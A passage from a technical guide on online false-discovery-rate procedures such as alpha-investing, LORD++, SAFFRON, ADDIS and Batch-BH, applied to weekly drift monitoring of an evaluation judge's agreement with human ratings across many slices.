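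Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once. The team could rerun it every week on the whole history, but this can keep changing past decisions, as Robertson and colleagues point out. An alarm from March might disappear in June, after the team has acted on it. An online procedure sets each test's significance level using earlier results and never changes past decisions.

### Alpha-spending and its shrinking levels

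The simplest online procedure is *alpha-spending*. The team picks levels $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ whose sum is at most $\alpha$ and tests the *i*-th hypothesis at level $\alpha_i$. By the union bound, the FWER stays at or below $\alpha$ however long the monitoring lasts and however the tests depend on each other. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, give two suitable sequences:

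$$\alpha_i = \frac{\alpha}{2^i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 i^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first sequence falls below 0.0001, the weekly Bonferroni level for 500 slices, at the ninth test, and the second at the eighteenth. At test 501, the first of the second week, the second sequence is down to about 0.00000012. Even at the higher level of 0.000002, the power to detect a fall in agreement from 0.85 to 0.80 was only about 0.4%.

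Every infinite sequence of levels has this problem, because the levels can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. With a budget of 0.05, at most 500 tests can have a level of 0.0001 or more, and the running example has 500 tests a week. In simulations of 1,000 tests by Robertson and colleagues, alpha-spending had power below 0.2 whatever the share of false null hypotheses.

### Foster and Stine's rule

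Alpha-investing keeps a running balance called *alpha-wealth*, written $W$. In its simplest form, the balance starts at $W(0) = \alpha$. Before test *j*, the team picks a level $\alpha_j$ for which the possible loss, $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$, is no larger than the current balance. The result then changes the balance:

$$W(j) = \begin{cases} W(j-1) + \alpha & \text{if } p_j \le \alpha_j \text{ (alarm)} \\[4pt] W(j-1) - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if } p_j > \alpha_j \text{ (no alarm)} \end{cases}$$

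A test at level 0.01 therefore reduces the error budget by 0.0101 if it raises no alarm. An alarm adds to the budget because the team wants to limit the share of alarms that are false. With more alarms in total, the same share allows more false ones.

The rule leaves the choice of levels to the team. Suppose it risks a fifth of its current wealth on every test, with $\alpha = 0.05$. Eight slices, A to H, give these results:

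| Slice | p-value | Wealth before | Level | Alarm? | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.0500 | 0.0099 | No | 0.0400 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.0400 | 0.0079 | No | 0.0320 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.0320 | 0.0064 | No | 0.0256 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.0256 | 0.0051 | Yes | 0.0756 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.0756 | 0.0149 | No | 0.0605 |
| F | 0.57 | 0.0605 | 0.0120 | No | 0.0484 |
| G | 0.12 | 0.0484 | 0.0096 | No | 0.0387 |
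| H | 0.009 | 0.0387 | 0.0077 | No | 0.0310 |

The first three tests use up nearly half of the team's wealth. The alarm on D then nearly triples the remainder, and the level for E is higher than the level for A was. By H, the level has fallen again, and H's p-value is slightly too high to raise an alarm.

### The mFDR guarantee

The rule controls a relative of the FDR called the *modified false discovery rate* (mFDR). With *V* and *R* now counting the false alarms and all alarms since monitoring began, the guarantee is

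$$\text{mFDR} = \frac{E[V]}{E[R] + 1} \le \alpha.$$

To see why it holds, consider the quantity $\alpha(R+1) - V - W$, which is zero at the start. Each test changes it by one of these amounts:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy slice | −1 | $+\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ |
| Degraded slice | 0 | $+\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ |

After an alarm, $\alpha R$ and $W$ both grow by $\alpha$ and cancel, which leaves −1 if the alarm is false. A healthy slice raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha_j$, so its average change is at least

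$$-\alpha_j + (1-\alpha_j)\cdot\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} = 0.$$

The average of the whole quantity therefore never drops below zero. Since the wealth is never negative, $E[V]$ can't exceed $\alpha(E[R]+1)$. The loss has its odd form because that makes it just large enough to balance the risk of one false alarm.

The argument requires that, given all the alarms so far, a healthy slice still has a probability of at most $\alpha_j$ of raising an alarm. Independent tests satisfy this condition, but tests on slices that share a judge may not, because whatever caused a false alarm in one slice could also affect the next.

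If nothing ever degrades, every alarm is false and $R = V$. The bound then becomes $E[V] \le \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or about 0.053 expected false alarms over the monitor's entire life. Weekly Bonferroni allows up to 2.6 a year.

The mFDR divides the average number of false alarms by one plus the average number of alarms, while the FDR averages the fraction of alarms that are false. In the five invented weeks used earlier to illustrate the FDR, the mFDR is 0.8/(2.6 + 1) = 0.22 and the FDR is 0.34. The gap would be much wider if, in ten repetitions of the same year, nine produced a single false alarm each and the tenth produced 199 real alarms and one false one. The mFDR would then be 1/(20.9 + 1), or about 0.046, but the FDR would be about 0.90. A team that lives through only one of those years would most likely get a single alarm, and it would be false.

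Foster and Stine concede that the mFDR is the weaker criterion. To compensate, they prove that their bound also holds at every alarm, for instance if a team pauses to review its results after the tenth. Robertson and colleagues note that the mFDR and FDR were very similar in some simulations, though not in general. They recommend the FDR by default and the mFDR where no suitable procedure is proven to control the FDR.

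### Why the original rule has no FDR proof

The standard proof of FDR control for this family of procedures needs independent p-values and a *monotone* procedure, meaning that an extra alarm in the past never lowers a later level. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2019) point out in *SAFFRON* that the original alpha-investing rule doesn't guarantee this, because it sets each level as a fraction of the current wealth. FDR control is also possible without independence, but only with modified rules. Robertson and Wason describe one that discounts the wealth according to how many tests the team has already run.

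An extra alarm adds wealth, but it can also lower the levels of later tests by making the team spend faster. Suppose failures tend to cluster, so the team normally risks 1% of its wealth on a test but risks half of its remaining wealth on each of the five tests after an alarm. Starting from 0.05, an alarm doubles the wealth to 0.10, and five tests without another alarm then reduce it to about 0.003. The team then goes back to risking 1%, so the next test's level is about 0.00003. Without the first alarm, the wealth would be about 0.047 and the level about 0.0005.

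This matters because each false alarm adds $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion, and $R$ includes later alarms. In a monotone procedure, a false alarm can only raise later levels, which tends to increase $R$ and shrink the false alarm's share. If a false alarm can lower later levels, it may prevent real alarms and so make up a larger share. The proof then fails, but that doesn't show that the FDR exceeds $\alpha$ in any realistic case.

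The monotone version in *SAFFRON* spreads the initial wealth and every payout over later tests according to a fixed schedule of declining shares, so an extra alarm raises later levels and never lowers them. This version controls the FDR if the healthy slices' p-values are independent of each other and of the other slices' p-values. In simulations by Ramdas and colleagues, its power was similar to that of the original rule and sometimes higher, and its levels fluctuated less. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, a monotone version overtook Benjamini-Hochberg only when roughly half or more of the null hypotheses were false, which is far above the share in a monitor where 1% of slices have degraded.

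### The same p-values in a different order

Suppose slices D and H had caused trouble in earlier months, so the team tests them first and leaves the other six in their old order. It still risks a fifth of its wealth on each test.

| Slice | p-value | Wealth before | Level | Alarm? | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.003 | 0.0500 | 0.0099 | Yes | 0.1000 |
| H | 0.009 | 0.1000 | 0.0196 | Yes | 0.1500 |
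| A | 0.41 | 0.1500 | 0.0291 | No | 0.1200 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.1200 | 0.0234 | Yes | 0.1700 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.1700 | 0.0329 | No | 0.1360 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.1360 | 0.0265 | No | 0.1088 |
| F | 0.57 | 0.1088 | 0.0213 | No | 0.0870 |
| G | 0.12 | 0.0870 | 0.0171 | No | 0.0696 |

The same eight p-values now produce three alarms instead of one. If the team uses the first order but moves D to the end, there are no alarms, because the level has dropped to 0.0021 by the time D is tested. Benjamini-Hochberg flags D and H in any order.

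This sensitivity can be useful. In *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) give it as a reason to test one by one even when a whole batch of p-values is ready, as it is at the end of each week here. If the team can guess which slices have degraded and test those first, a carefully designed online procedure may find more of them than Benjamini-Hochberg with the same FDR guarantee.

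The team may test the slices in any order, provided it chooses the order without looking at this week's results. It can use past alarms, last week's p-values, user complaints, or an edit to the judge's prompt for legal questions. A slice with a bad record is more likely to have degraded, but if it is healthy and the team draws a fresh sample, its chance of a false alarm this week is still at most $\alpha_j$.

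Sorting by this week's p-values violates the condition. Suppose all 500 slices are healthy and independent. The first slice tested then has the smallest of 500 p-values, which is below the first test's level of 0.0099 in more than 99% of weeks. That false alarm adds to the wealth and roughly doubles the level, so the second-smallest p-value is almost certainly below the new level too. The wealth grows so quickly that the rule typically flags more than 300 healthy slices.

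A team that tries several orders and keeps the one it likes best has a milder form of the same problem. Someone who would prefer not to see alarms can also abuse the order without breaking any condition, by putting the riskiest slices last, when little wealth is likely to be left. The mFDR guarantee still holds because it limits false alarms but not missed degradation. It would be sensible to write down the rule for ordering slices before monitoring begins.

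### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that uses alpha-investing as it searches for groups of examples on which a trained classifier does badly. It starts with slices defined by a single feature value, such as one occupation, and compares each slice's average loss with that of all the other examples. To count as problematic, a slice must have a significantly higher loss on Welch's t-test, a comparison of two means that allows for unequal variances. The difference must also exceed a minimum effect size, measured in standard deviations. Slice Finder then adds a second feature value to split the slices that didn't qualify, and continues until it has found as many problematic slices as the user asked for.

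Chung and colleagues say they prefer alpha-investing to Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg mainly because nobody knows in advance how many tests such a search will take. Their tool orders slices by fewest conditions, then largest size, then greatest effect. It uses the "Best-foot-forward" policy, which risks all the available wealth on every test, on the assumption that most true discoveries come early.

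That assumption is a poor fit for drift monitoring. Under Foster and Stine's rule, a team that risks all its wealth on each test has none left after the first test without an alarm. If the initial wealth is 0.05 and the first slice is healthy, there is a 95% chance that testing ends permanently after that slice.

In their experiment on error control, Chung and colleagues used census records and a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg for values of $\alpha$ up to 0.01, and they claim that it slightly outperformed both in the accuracy of the slices it found. The evidence is hard to assess. They write that Benjamini-Hochberg has a higher false discovery rate than itself, which seems to confuse two of the procedures. They also criticise Bonferroni both for being conservative and for having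 a high false discovery rate, an unlikely combination. They don't explain how they decided which discoveries were false in this comparison. In other experiments they planted problematic slices by flipping labels at random, but skipped the significance tests.

Another weakness is that Slice Finder computes the effect size from the same data as the t-test and tests only the slices that pass the effect-size threshold. Chung and colleagues set this threshold to 0.4 in several experiments. For a healthy slice of 25 examples, an effect of 0.4 corresponds to a t-statistic of $0.4 \times \sqrt{25} = 2$ and a p-value of about 0.03, if the remaining data are plentiful and equally variable. Among 1,000 healthy slices of this size, roughly 30 would pass the threshold by chance. Each would then also pass a test at 0.048, the level that an initial wealth of 0.05 allows, and add a payout to the wealth.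 The other 970 or so would never be tested, so they would not reduce the wealth.

Larger slices are safer, since chance rarely produces an effect of 0.4 in them. The smallest of the five slices the main search recommended on the census data has 67 examples and an effect size of 0.94, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But a team that copies this design for small slices shouldn't rely on the mFDR guarantee. It could screen slices on one sample and test the ones that pass on another.

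*AutoSlicer* (2022), a later slice-finding tool, compares p-values with a user-set threshold and subdivides slices from a queue sorted by p-value. This may be an efficient search, but a team adding alpha-investing would need fresh data for the tests, because the queue depends on the current p-values.

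## LORD and the procedures that followed it

Alpha-investing leaves the team to decide how much wealth to risk on each test, and the original rule has no proof of FDR control. Javanmard and Montanari's LORD (*levels based on recent discovery*) solves both problems by spending the wealth on a fixed schedule. Ramdas and colleagues improved it in 2017, and most later procedures build on their version, LORD++.

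### The LORD++ levels

LORD++ tests hypothesis number *t* at the level

$$\alpha_t = w_0\,\gamma_t + (\alpha - w_0)\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha \sum_{j \ge 2,\ \tau_j < t} \gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target FDR, $w_0$ is the initial wealth, between 0 and $\alpha$, and $\tau_j$ is the number of the test that raised the *j*-th alarm. The weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ never increase and add up to 1. A weight with an index of zero or less counts as zero, so the second term is zero until after the first alarm.

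The first term spreads the initial wealth over all future tests. The first alarm adds $\alpha - w_0$ to the budget, and each later alarm adds $\alpha$. The same weights spread each added amount over the tests that follow, starting with the next one.

For example, let $\alpha = 0.05$, $w_0 = 0.025$ and $\gamma_j = 1/(j(j+1))$, so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Suppose the third and fifth tests raise alarms.

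| Test | From initial wealth | From first alarm | From second alarm | Level | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | – | – | 0.0125 | No |
| 2 | 0.0042 | – | – | 0.0042 | No |
| 3 | 0.0021 | – | – | 0.0021 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 0.0125 | – | 0.01375 | No |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | – | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0006 | 0.0021 | 0.0250 | 0.0277 | No |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | No |

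This schedule is stricter than the alpha-investing rule in the earlier example with slices A to H. With the same p-values in the original order, LORD++ raises no alarm, because the test level has fallen to 0.00125 by slice D, whose p-value is 0.003. If the team tests D and H first, LORD++ flags both.

### The estimate that LORD++ keeps below the target

A test at level $\alpha_j$ on a healthy slice produces at most $\alpha_j$ false alarms on average. The sum of all levels so far is therefore a cautious estimate of the number of false alarms, since it treats every slice as healthy. Dividing by the number of alarms $R(t)$ gives an estimate of the false discovery proportion:

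$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(t) = \frac{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_t}{\max(R(t), 1)}.$$

After the seventh test in the table, the levels add up to 0.075 and there have been two alarms, so the estimate is about 0.038. It can never exceed 0.05, because LORD++ only spends what it has received. After *R* alarms it has received at most

$$w_0 + (\alpha - w_0) + \alpha(R-1) = \alpha R.$$

This is also why the first alarm adds less wealth than later ones. The denominator is 1 both before and after the first alarm, so that alarm does not raise the number of false alarms allowed, and the initial wealth plus the wealth it adds cannot exceed $\alpha$. The original LORD added only $\alpha - w_0$ for every alarm. LORD++ adds more from the second alarm onwards with the same FDR guarantee, so its power is at least as high.

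LORD++ is also monotone, since an extra alarm never lowers a later level. Ramdas and colleagues use this to show that, when the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most the expected value of the estimate, and so at most $\alpha$ after any number of tests.

### What a quiet week does to the levels

If no test raises an alarm, only the first term of the formula remains. With the weights above, the 500th level is

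$$\frac{0.025}{500 \times 501} \approx 0.0000001,$$

a thousandth of the 0.0001 that Bonferroni gives each slice in one week. The first week has used up 99.8% of the initial wealth, so the second week starts with almost nothing.

Other weights decline more slowly. Ramdas and colleagues suggest a sequence that Javanmard and Montanari derived for tests on normally distributed data:

$$\gamma_j = 0.0722\,\frac{\log(\max(j,2))}{j\,e^{\sqrt{\log j}}}.$$

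A team that knows when monitoring will end can also give every test the same weight. The table compares the three choices for a service that raises no alarm for a year (26,000 tests).

| Weights | Level at test 1 | Level at test 500 | Level at test 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(j(j+1))$ | 0.0125 | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Slower sequence | 0.00125 | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
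| Equal for one year | $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The slower sequence starts at a tenth of the level but is about 19 times higher by test 500. Even so, its power at that point to detect a fall in agreement from 0.85 to 0.80 is only about 0.4%, compared with 3% under weekly Bonferroni. After the quiet year, its power is about 0.03%. The monitor would still detect a collapse to 0.70 slightly less than half the time, but it would miss nearly all moderate drift.

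Ramdas and colleagues call this failure *alpha-death*. After a long run of tests with no drift, the procedure has so little wealth left that it can hardly reject anything, and only a very small p-value can restore that wealth. They accept this when a fixed batch of hypotheses is tested one by one, because such a batch justifies only a fixed number of false alarms. It is unacceptable for a service that runs indefinitely, because the first real drift may come after months without any.

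Simulations by Robertson and colleagues are consistent with this arithmetic. In streams of 1,000 tests, LORD++ was much more powerful than alpha-spending unless the share of false null hypotheses was close to zero, but it was substantially less powerful than Benjamini-Hochberg at every share. Robertson and colleagues also cite a proof by Chen and Arias-Castro that LORD is as powerful as Benjamini-Hochberg to first order as the number of tests grows without limit. The proof is for a normal model, and its result evidently doesn't apply to streams of 1,000 tests.

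### SAFFRON and the share of healthy slices

LORD++ charges the budget for every test, although a degraded slice can't produce a false alarm. *SAFFRON*, a later procedure by Ramdas and colleagues, estimates how much of the budget went on healthy slices and charges only for that. It picks a cutoff $\lambda$, usually 0.5, and replaces the sum of levels with

$$\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_j\, \frac{\mathbf{1}\{p_j > \lambda\}}{1-\lambda}.$$

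With $\lambda = 0.5$, a test uses none of the error budget if its p-value is 0.5 or lower, and twice its level otherwise. A healthy slice's p-value is above 0.5 about half the time, so its test uses its full level on average. A badly degraded slice almost never has a p-value that large, so testing it uses very little of the budget on average.

Suppose a team runs ten tests at level 0.01, four on badly degraded slices and six on healthy ones, and three of the healthy slices have p-values above $\lambda = 0.5$. LORD++ deducts 0.10 for the ten tests. SAFFRON deducts 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, which equals the combined level of the six healthy tests. However, SAFFRON also multiplies the initial wealth and all wealth added after rejections by $1-\lambda$, so it starts with half as much.

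The amount SAFFRON saves depends on the share of degraded slices. If 5 slices out of 500 have degraded, the other 495 tests still use up their full level of the error budget on average, so SAFFRON saves at most 1%. SAFFRON is also subject to alpha-death. With its default weights, proportional to $j^{-1.6}$, its test level would be about 0.0000008 after 500 tests of healthy slices.

Foster and Stine's original alpha-investing rule is closely related to SAFFRON. If $\lambda$ for each test equals that test's level $\alpha_j$, SAFFRON deducts $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ from the alpha-wealth when there is no alarm and nothing when there is one, exactly as their rule does.

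### ADDIS and very large p-values

Tian and Ramdas proposed a further saving in *ADDIS* (2019). The procedure discards every p-value above a second cutoff, usually 0.5, as if that test had never taken place. With a cutoff of 0.5, it doubles the remaining p-values to correct for the selection, then applies a rule like SAFFRON's.

If healthy p-values are uniform, this gains nothing, because the procedure runs half as many tests on p-values twice as large. It helps when healthy p-values tend to be larger than uniform ones, in which case statisticians call the null hypotheses *conservative*. A tolerance has this effect. Suppose agreement with humans is 0.85 in a healthy slice and the team ignores falls of up to 0.02, so the null hypothesis is that agreement is at least 0.83. The slice's p-value is then above 0.5 in about 81% of weeks, or about 98% with a tolerance of 0.05. ADDIS discards the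 tests with p-values above 0.5, so they use none of the budget.

*ADDIS* reports simulations in which its procedure had much higher power than earlier ones when many null hypotheses were conservative, and rarely had lower power otherwise. ADDIS is therefore a better choice for a monitor with a generous tolerance than SAFFRON, whose advantage depends on many slices having degraded.

### Reported gains over LORD++

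In the simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON outperformed LORD++ when more than 5% of the null hypotheses were false, and it outperformed Benjamini-Hochberg above 50%. ADDIS outperformed Benjamini-Hochberg above 20%, but the simulated healthy effects lay slightly on the safe side of the null hypothesis, which favours ADDIS. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, found that SAFFRON and ADDIS improved only slightly on LORD, typically when more than half of the null hypotheses were false, and that all three performed equally badly when false null hypotheses were rare. The two sets of results differ on where the gain begins, but neither showed a gain from estimating the share of healthy slices when that share was 99%.

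Robertson and colleagues also applied the procedures to two sets of 172,328 p-values each, from a database of mice in which researchers had disabled single genes. One set came from tests of whether the disabled gene affected a trait, and the other from tests of whether that effect differed between the sexes.

| Procedure | Rejections, gene effect | Rejections, sex difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 35,575 | 20,887 |
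| Benjamini-Hochberg | 12,907 | 2,084 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 | 1,705 |
| ADDIS | 12,558 | 1,713 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 | 1,193 |
| Fixed level of 0.0001 | 4,158 | 969 |
| Alpha-spending | 795 | 60 |

Nobody knows which rejections are correct, so these counts don't measure power directly. False null hypotheses also seem to be far more common here than in a drift monitor. The row for the fixed level is the most relevant to monitoring. The database's pipeline uses this level, which allows an average of at most about 17 false rejections in each set of tests. Testing at this level rejected 969 hypotheses about sex differences, not many fewer than LORD++, and it doesn't require tracking wealth or risk alpha-death.

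Short streams are especially hard for LORD++. It rejected no null hypotheses in seven treatment comparisons from a prostate cancer trial, although the smallest p-value was 0.001. SAFFRON and Benjamini-Hochberg each rejected two.

### Known failures that keep paying

An online procedure can also have too much wealth. After many alarms, it tests later hypotheses at lenient levels, even those unrelated to the earlier failures. Ramdas and colleagues call this *piggybacking*.

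In weekly monitoring, unrepaired slices can make LORD++ test healthy slices at much looser levels. Suppose the judge has broken badly on ten slices, the team knows this, and the repair will take months. The broken slices stay in the weekly test, one in every 50, and each raises an alarm every week. Each alarm adds 0.05 to the error budget for later tests, so the ten add 0.5 a week. With weights of $1/(j(j+1))$, LORD++ allocates nearly all of this to the 490 healthy slices. A healthy slice tested right after a broken one gets a level of about 0.025, which is 250 times the weekly Bonferroni level.

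Using 0.5 of the budget each week to test healthy slices produces about 0.5 false alarms a week. False alarms also add to the budget, so the total comes to about 27 a year. The procedure's guarantee still holds, since 27 false alarms among some 547 is just under 5%. But the other 520 only repeat what the team already knows. If nothing else drifts, every alarm that prompts a new investigation is false. Without the ten broken slices, the probability of even one false alarm would be at most 0.025, however long monitoring lasted.

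Ramdas and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulated stream of 2,000 tests. Most null hypotheses were false in the first thousand tests and true in the second. By the halfway point, LORD++ had built up so much wealth that the number of false alarms among its recent ones then rose sharply, even though it controls the FDR over the whole stream.

As with Benjamini-Hochberg, the team can leave out known failures, in this case by dropping each slice after its first alarm and readmitting it after the repair. The ten slices then add 0.475 to the wealth once, instead of 0.5 every week. Dropping slices doesn't remove wealth earned from failures that the team has already repaired, or prevent alpha-death.

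### Decaying memory

For both failures, Ramdas and colleagues propose an error rate that gradually forgets old alarms. They pick a discount factor $\delta$ slightly below 1 and multiply the weight of every past alarm by $\delta$ at each new test:

$$\text{mem-FDR}(T) = E\left[\frac{V_\delta(T)}{\max(R_\delta(T), 1)}\right], \qquad R_\delta(T) = \sum_{t \le T} \delta^{\,T-t} R_t.$$

$R_t$ is 1 if test *t* raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $V_\delta$ is the same sum over false alarms only. With $\delta = 0.99$, an alarm loses half its weight in 69 tests, which is about a seventh of a round in the running example. One round after the alarm, less than 1% of its weight is left. A half-life of four weeks would need $\delta \approx 0.99965$.

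A version of LORD++ for this error rate discounts the wealth earned from old alarms in the same way. In the simulation with two halves, it smoothed out most of the spike with little loss of power. But discounting makes alpha-death worse, because wealth from an alarm fades even faster. Ramdas and colleagues therefore let the procedure stop testing when its wealth is too low, wait until the discounted number of alarms is close to zero, and start again. In their simulation where 1% of the null hypotheses were false, the procedure ran out of wealth and found nothing more without these pauses, but recovered with them.

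The pauses can be long. The simulation used $\delta = 0.99$ and restarted when the discounted number of alarms fell below 0.1, which takes about 229 tests after a single alarm, or nearly half of a monitor's weekly round. Rebjock and colleagues object that even a tiny p-value can't raise an alarm during a pause, and that nobody has proved that the procedure still controls the error rate after a restart.

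Their own solution needs no pauses. They replace the denominator with $R_\delta(T) + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant, and show that the levels then never have to fall below

$$\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\delta).$$

Old false alarms count less as they age, so the procedure can allow new ones at a steady rate. The table gives this minimum level for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$ in a year when nothing degrades. The power is for detecting a fall from 0.85 to 0.80.

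| Rule | Level for each test | False alarms in a healthy year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.99$ | 0.0005 | about 13 | 0.07 |
| $\delta = 0.99965$ | 0.000017 | about 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Weekly Bonferroni | 0.0001 | up to 2.6 | 0.03 |

The higher power comes from allowing more false alarms. With $\delta = 0.99$, the ordinary FDR for the year is nearly 1, because a false alarm is almost certain and no alarm is real, yet the discounted rate stays within its target. In a quiet period, the procedure is a fixed threshold set by $\delta$. Rebjock and colleagues acknowledge that in their simulations, the discounted procedures and fixed thresholds reached much the same combinations of precision and power. The advantage they claim is that a user can choose the target precision in advance, without labelled data.

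Rebjock and colleagues tested their procedures on streams of 20,000 simulated observations, with the share of anomalies ranging from 0.01% to 90%. As anomalies became rarer, the power of ordinary LORD and SAFFRON rapidly approached zero. The discounted versions, with $\delta = 0.99$, still found a substantial fraction of the anomalies and kept the discounted FDR under control, but their ordinary FDR rose, as expected from the table above.

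They also used a public dataset of server measurements in which 4.16% of time points are anomalous. The discounted procedures had more power at strict targets, and every procedure's discounted FDR was closer to the target than its ordinary FDR. This evidence is weaker because, for each time point, they took the smallest p-value across all of a server's measurements, and the smallest of several p-values is often low by chance. The anomalies are also too frequent to test how well the procedures detect rare ones, a problem Rebjock and colleagues themselves criticise in public datasets. They leave the choice of $\delta$ open, although it determines the number of false alarms in a quiet year.

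The discounted error rate is still in use. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) uses it as the design target for a system that decides in each time frame whether its environment is normal.

*Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) proposes a procedure that it claims avoids both alpha-death and piggybacking. The procedure replaces p-values with estimates of the probability that each null hypothesis is true, and this probability can vary along the stream. A rejection adds to the budget only if that probability is low, and a doubtful rejection reduces it. Robertson and colleagues note that the procedure controls the FDR only in the limit of many tests, and only if its statistical model is correct. A team that has recorded few real drifts would have difficulty checking such a model.

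### Testing the whole week as one batch

LORD and its successors test p-values in sequence, but a weekly round of 500 arrives all at once. If the team has no good reason to test one slice before another, an arbitrary order determines which slices get the lenient significance levels. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this by running Benjamini-Hochberg on each batch and changing only its level from week to week, so the order of slices within a week has no effect.

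Their procedure, Batch-BH, also keeps an estimate of the false discovery proportion at or below $\alpha$:

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{R_s^+\,\alpha_s}{A_s + R_s^+}.$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the Benjamini-Hochberg level in week *s*, $R_s$ is the number of alarms that week, and $A_s$ is the number of alarms in all the other weeks up to week *t*. $R_s^+$ is the largest number of alarms that week could have produced if one of its p-values had been zero. This is the device from the proof for Benjamini-Hochberg, and in practice $R_s^+$ is usually $R_s + 1$. With a single batch, the procedure reduces to Benjamini-Hochberg, and with batches of one test it is almost the same as LORD++. When every batch has *n* tests, the level for the next week is

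$$\alpha_{t+1} = \left(\alpha\sum_{s \le t+1}\gamma_s - \widehat{\text{FDP}}(t)\right)\frac{n + R_1 + \dots + R_t}{n}.$$

For batches of 100 or more, Zrnic and colleagues set the first two weights to 1/2 and the rest to zero. In the running example, the first week's level is 0.025. If ten slices raise alarms every week, the next two levels are about 0.0255 and 0.0245, so the monitor can keep testing. Alarms from known, unrepaired slices can sustain this budget too. At these levels, they would allow about 0.25 false alarms a week, half as many as under LORD++.

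If the p-values are independent and the procedure is monotone, Batch-BH controls the FDR both within each week and over all weeks together. In simulations of 3,000 tests, it was more powerful than LORD except when batches had ten tests and false null hypotheses were rare. A variant that estimates the share of true null hypotheses outperformed SAFFRON, particularly when at most 10% of the null hypotheses were false.

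Zrnic and colleagues also tried the procedures on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. That share is closer to the rate of real drift than the shares used in most simulations. They set the target FDR at 0.1 and averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Procedure | Power | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| LORD | 0.231 | 0.082 |
| Batch-BH, batches of 10 | 0.242 | 0.126 |
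| Batch-BH, batches of 100 | 0.299 | 0.102 |
| Batch-BH, batches of 1,000 | 0.260 | 0.082 |

The gains are modest, and larger batches aren't always better. Zrnic and colleagues suggest that the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds become too strict in a very large batch, but they leave the best size open. For weekly monitoring, the schedule of rounds determines the batch size anyway.

The weights need to be chosen more carefully, because with these weights Batch-BH would suffer alpha-death after two weeks without alarms. Each of those weeks adds its full level of 0.025 to the estimate, bringing it to 0.05, and the formula then gives a level of exactly zero for week three and every later week. This problem may not show up in the fraud data, because a p-value there was the share of legitimate transactions with a higher fraud score. For the most blatant frauds that share could be exactly zero, which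 raises an alarm even at a level of zero. A p-value from a count of matching verdicts is never zero, so it could not raise an alarm at that level.

A team that expects long quiet periods should spread the weights over many weeks. With equal weights for a year, the level in a quiet week is 0.05/52, or about 0.001. If an update breaks 100 slices at once, the threshold for the hundredth-smallest p-value is about 0.0002, twice the weekly Bonferroni level. If only one slice drifts, it is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.0000019, the same threshold as Bonferroni over all 26,000 tests of the year.

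## Repeated looks at the same slice

The procedures described so far draw a fresh sample from each slice every week. Earlier alarms may change the level of the next test, but each test uses only that week's answers, so small falls are very hard to find. If judge-human agreement in one of the 500 slices falls from 0.85 to 0.80, a weekly Bonferroni test has the same 3% chance of detecting it in the tenth week as in the first. A team could learn much more by combining several weeks of answers from the same slice. But an ordinary p-value loses its guarantee if the team recomputes it every week and acts as soon as it looks small.

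### New hypotheses and new looks

"Agreement in slice 12 is at least 0.85 this week" is one hypothesis. The same statement about slice 13 is another, and so is the statement about slice 12 next week, if only next week's answers count. The team could instead test the single hypothesis "agreement in slice 12 has been at least 0.85 since January" every week for a year, each time using all the answers collected so far. Each of those 52 tests is a *look* at the same hypothesis.

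If the team treated the 52 looks as 52 hypotheses, Bonferroni would still be valid, but only if the number of looks were fixed in advance. The proofs for Benjamini-Hochberg and LORD that assume independent p-values would no longer apply, because successive looks share data. The team would also overcount false alarms, since one that persisted for ten weeks would count as ten.

Sharing data between tests makes a false alarm only somewhat less likely. Two tests at 0.05 on fresh samples produce at least one false alarm with probability 0.0975. If the second test uses both weeks' answers, its result has a correlation of 0.71 with the first, and the probability is about 0.080. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python library for monitoring AI systems, gives the probability after *t* tests as $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. That formula is exact for independent tests but overstates the probability for accumulated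 data. In both cases, the probability approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

### Rolling windows and reused baselines

A rolling window is a common compromise. If the team tests the latest four weeks of answers, 800 in all, the power of a single test at 0.05 to detect a fall to 0.80 rises from 0.60 to about 0.98. But successive windows share three weeks of answers, so their results have a correlation of 0.75. In general, the results from windows of *w* weeks that start *k* weeks apart have a correlation of $1 - k/w$ until the windows stop overlapping.

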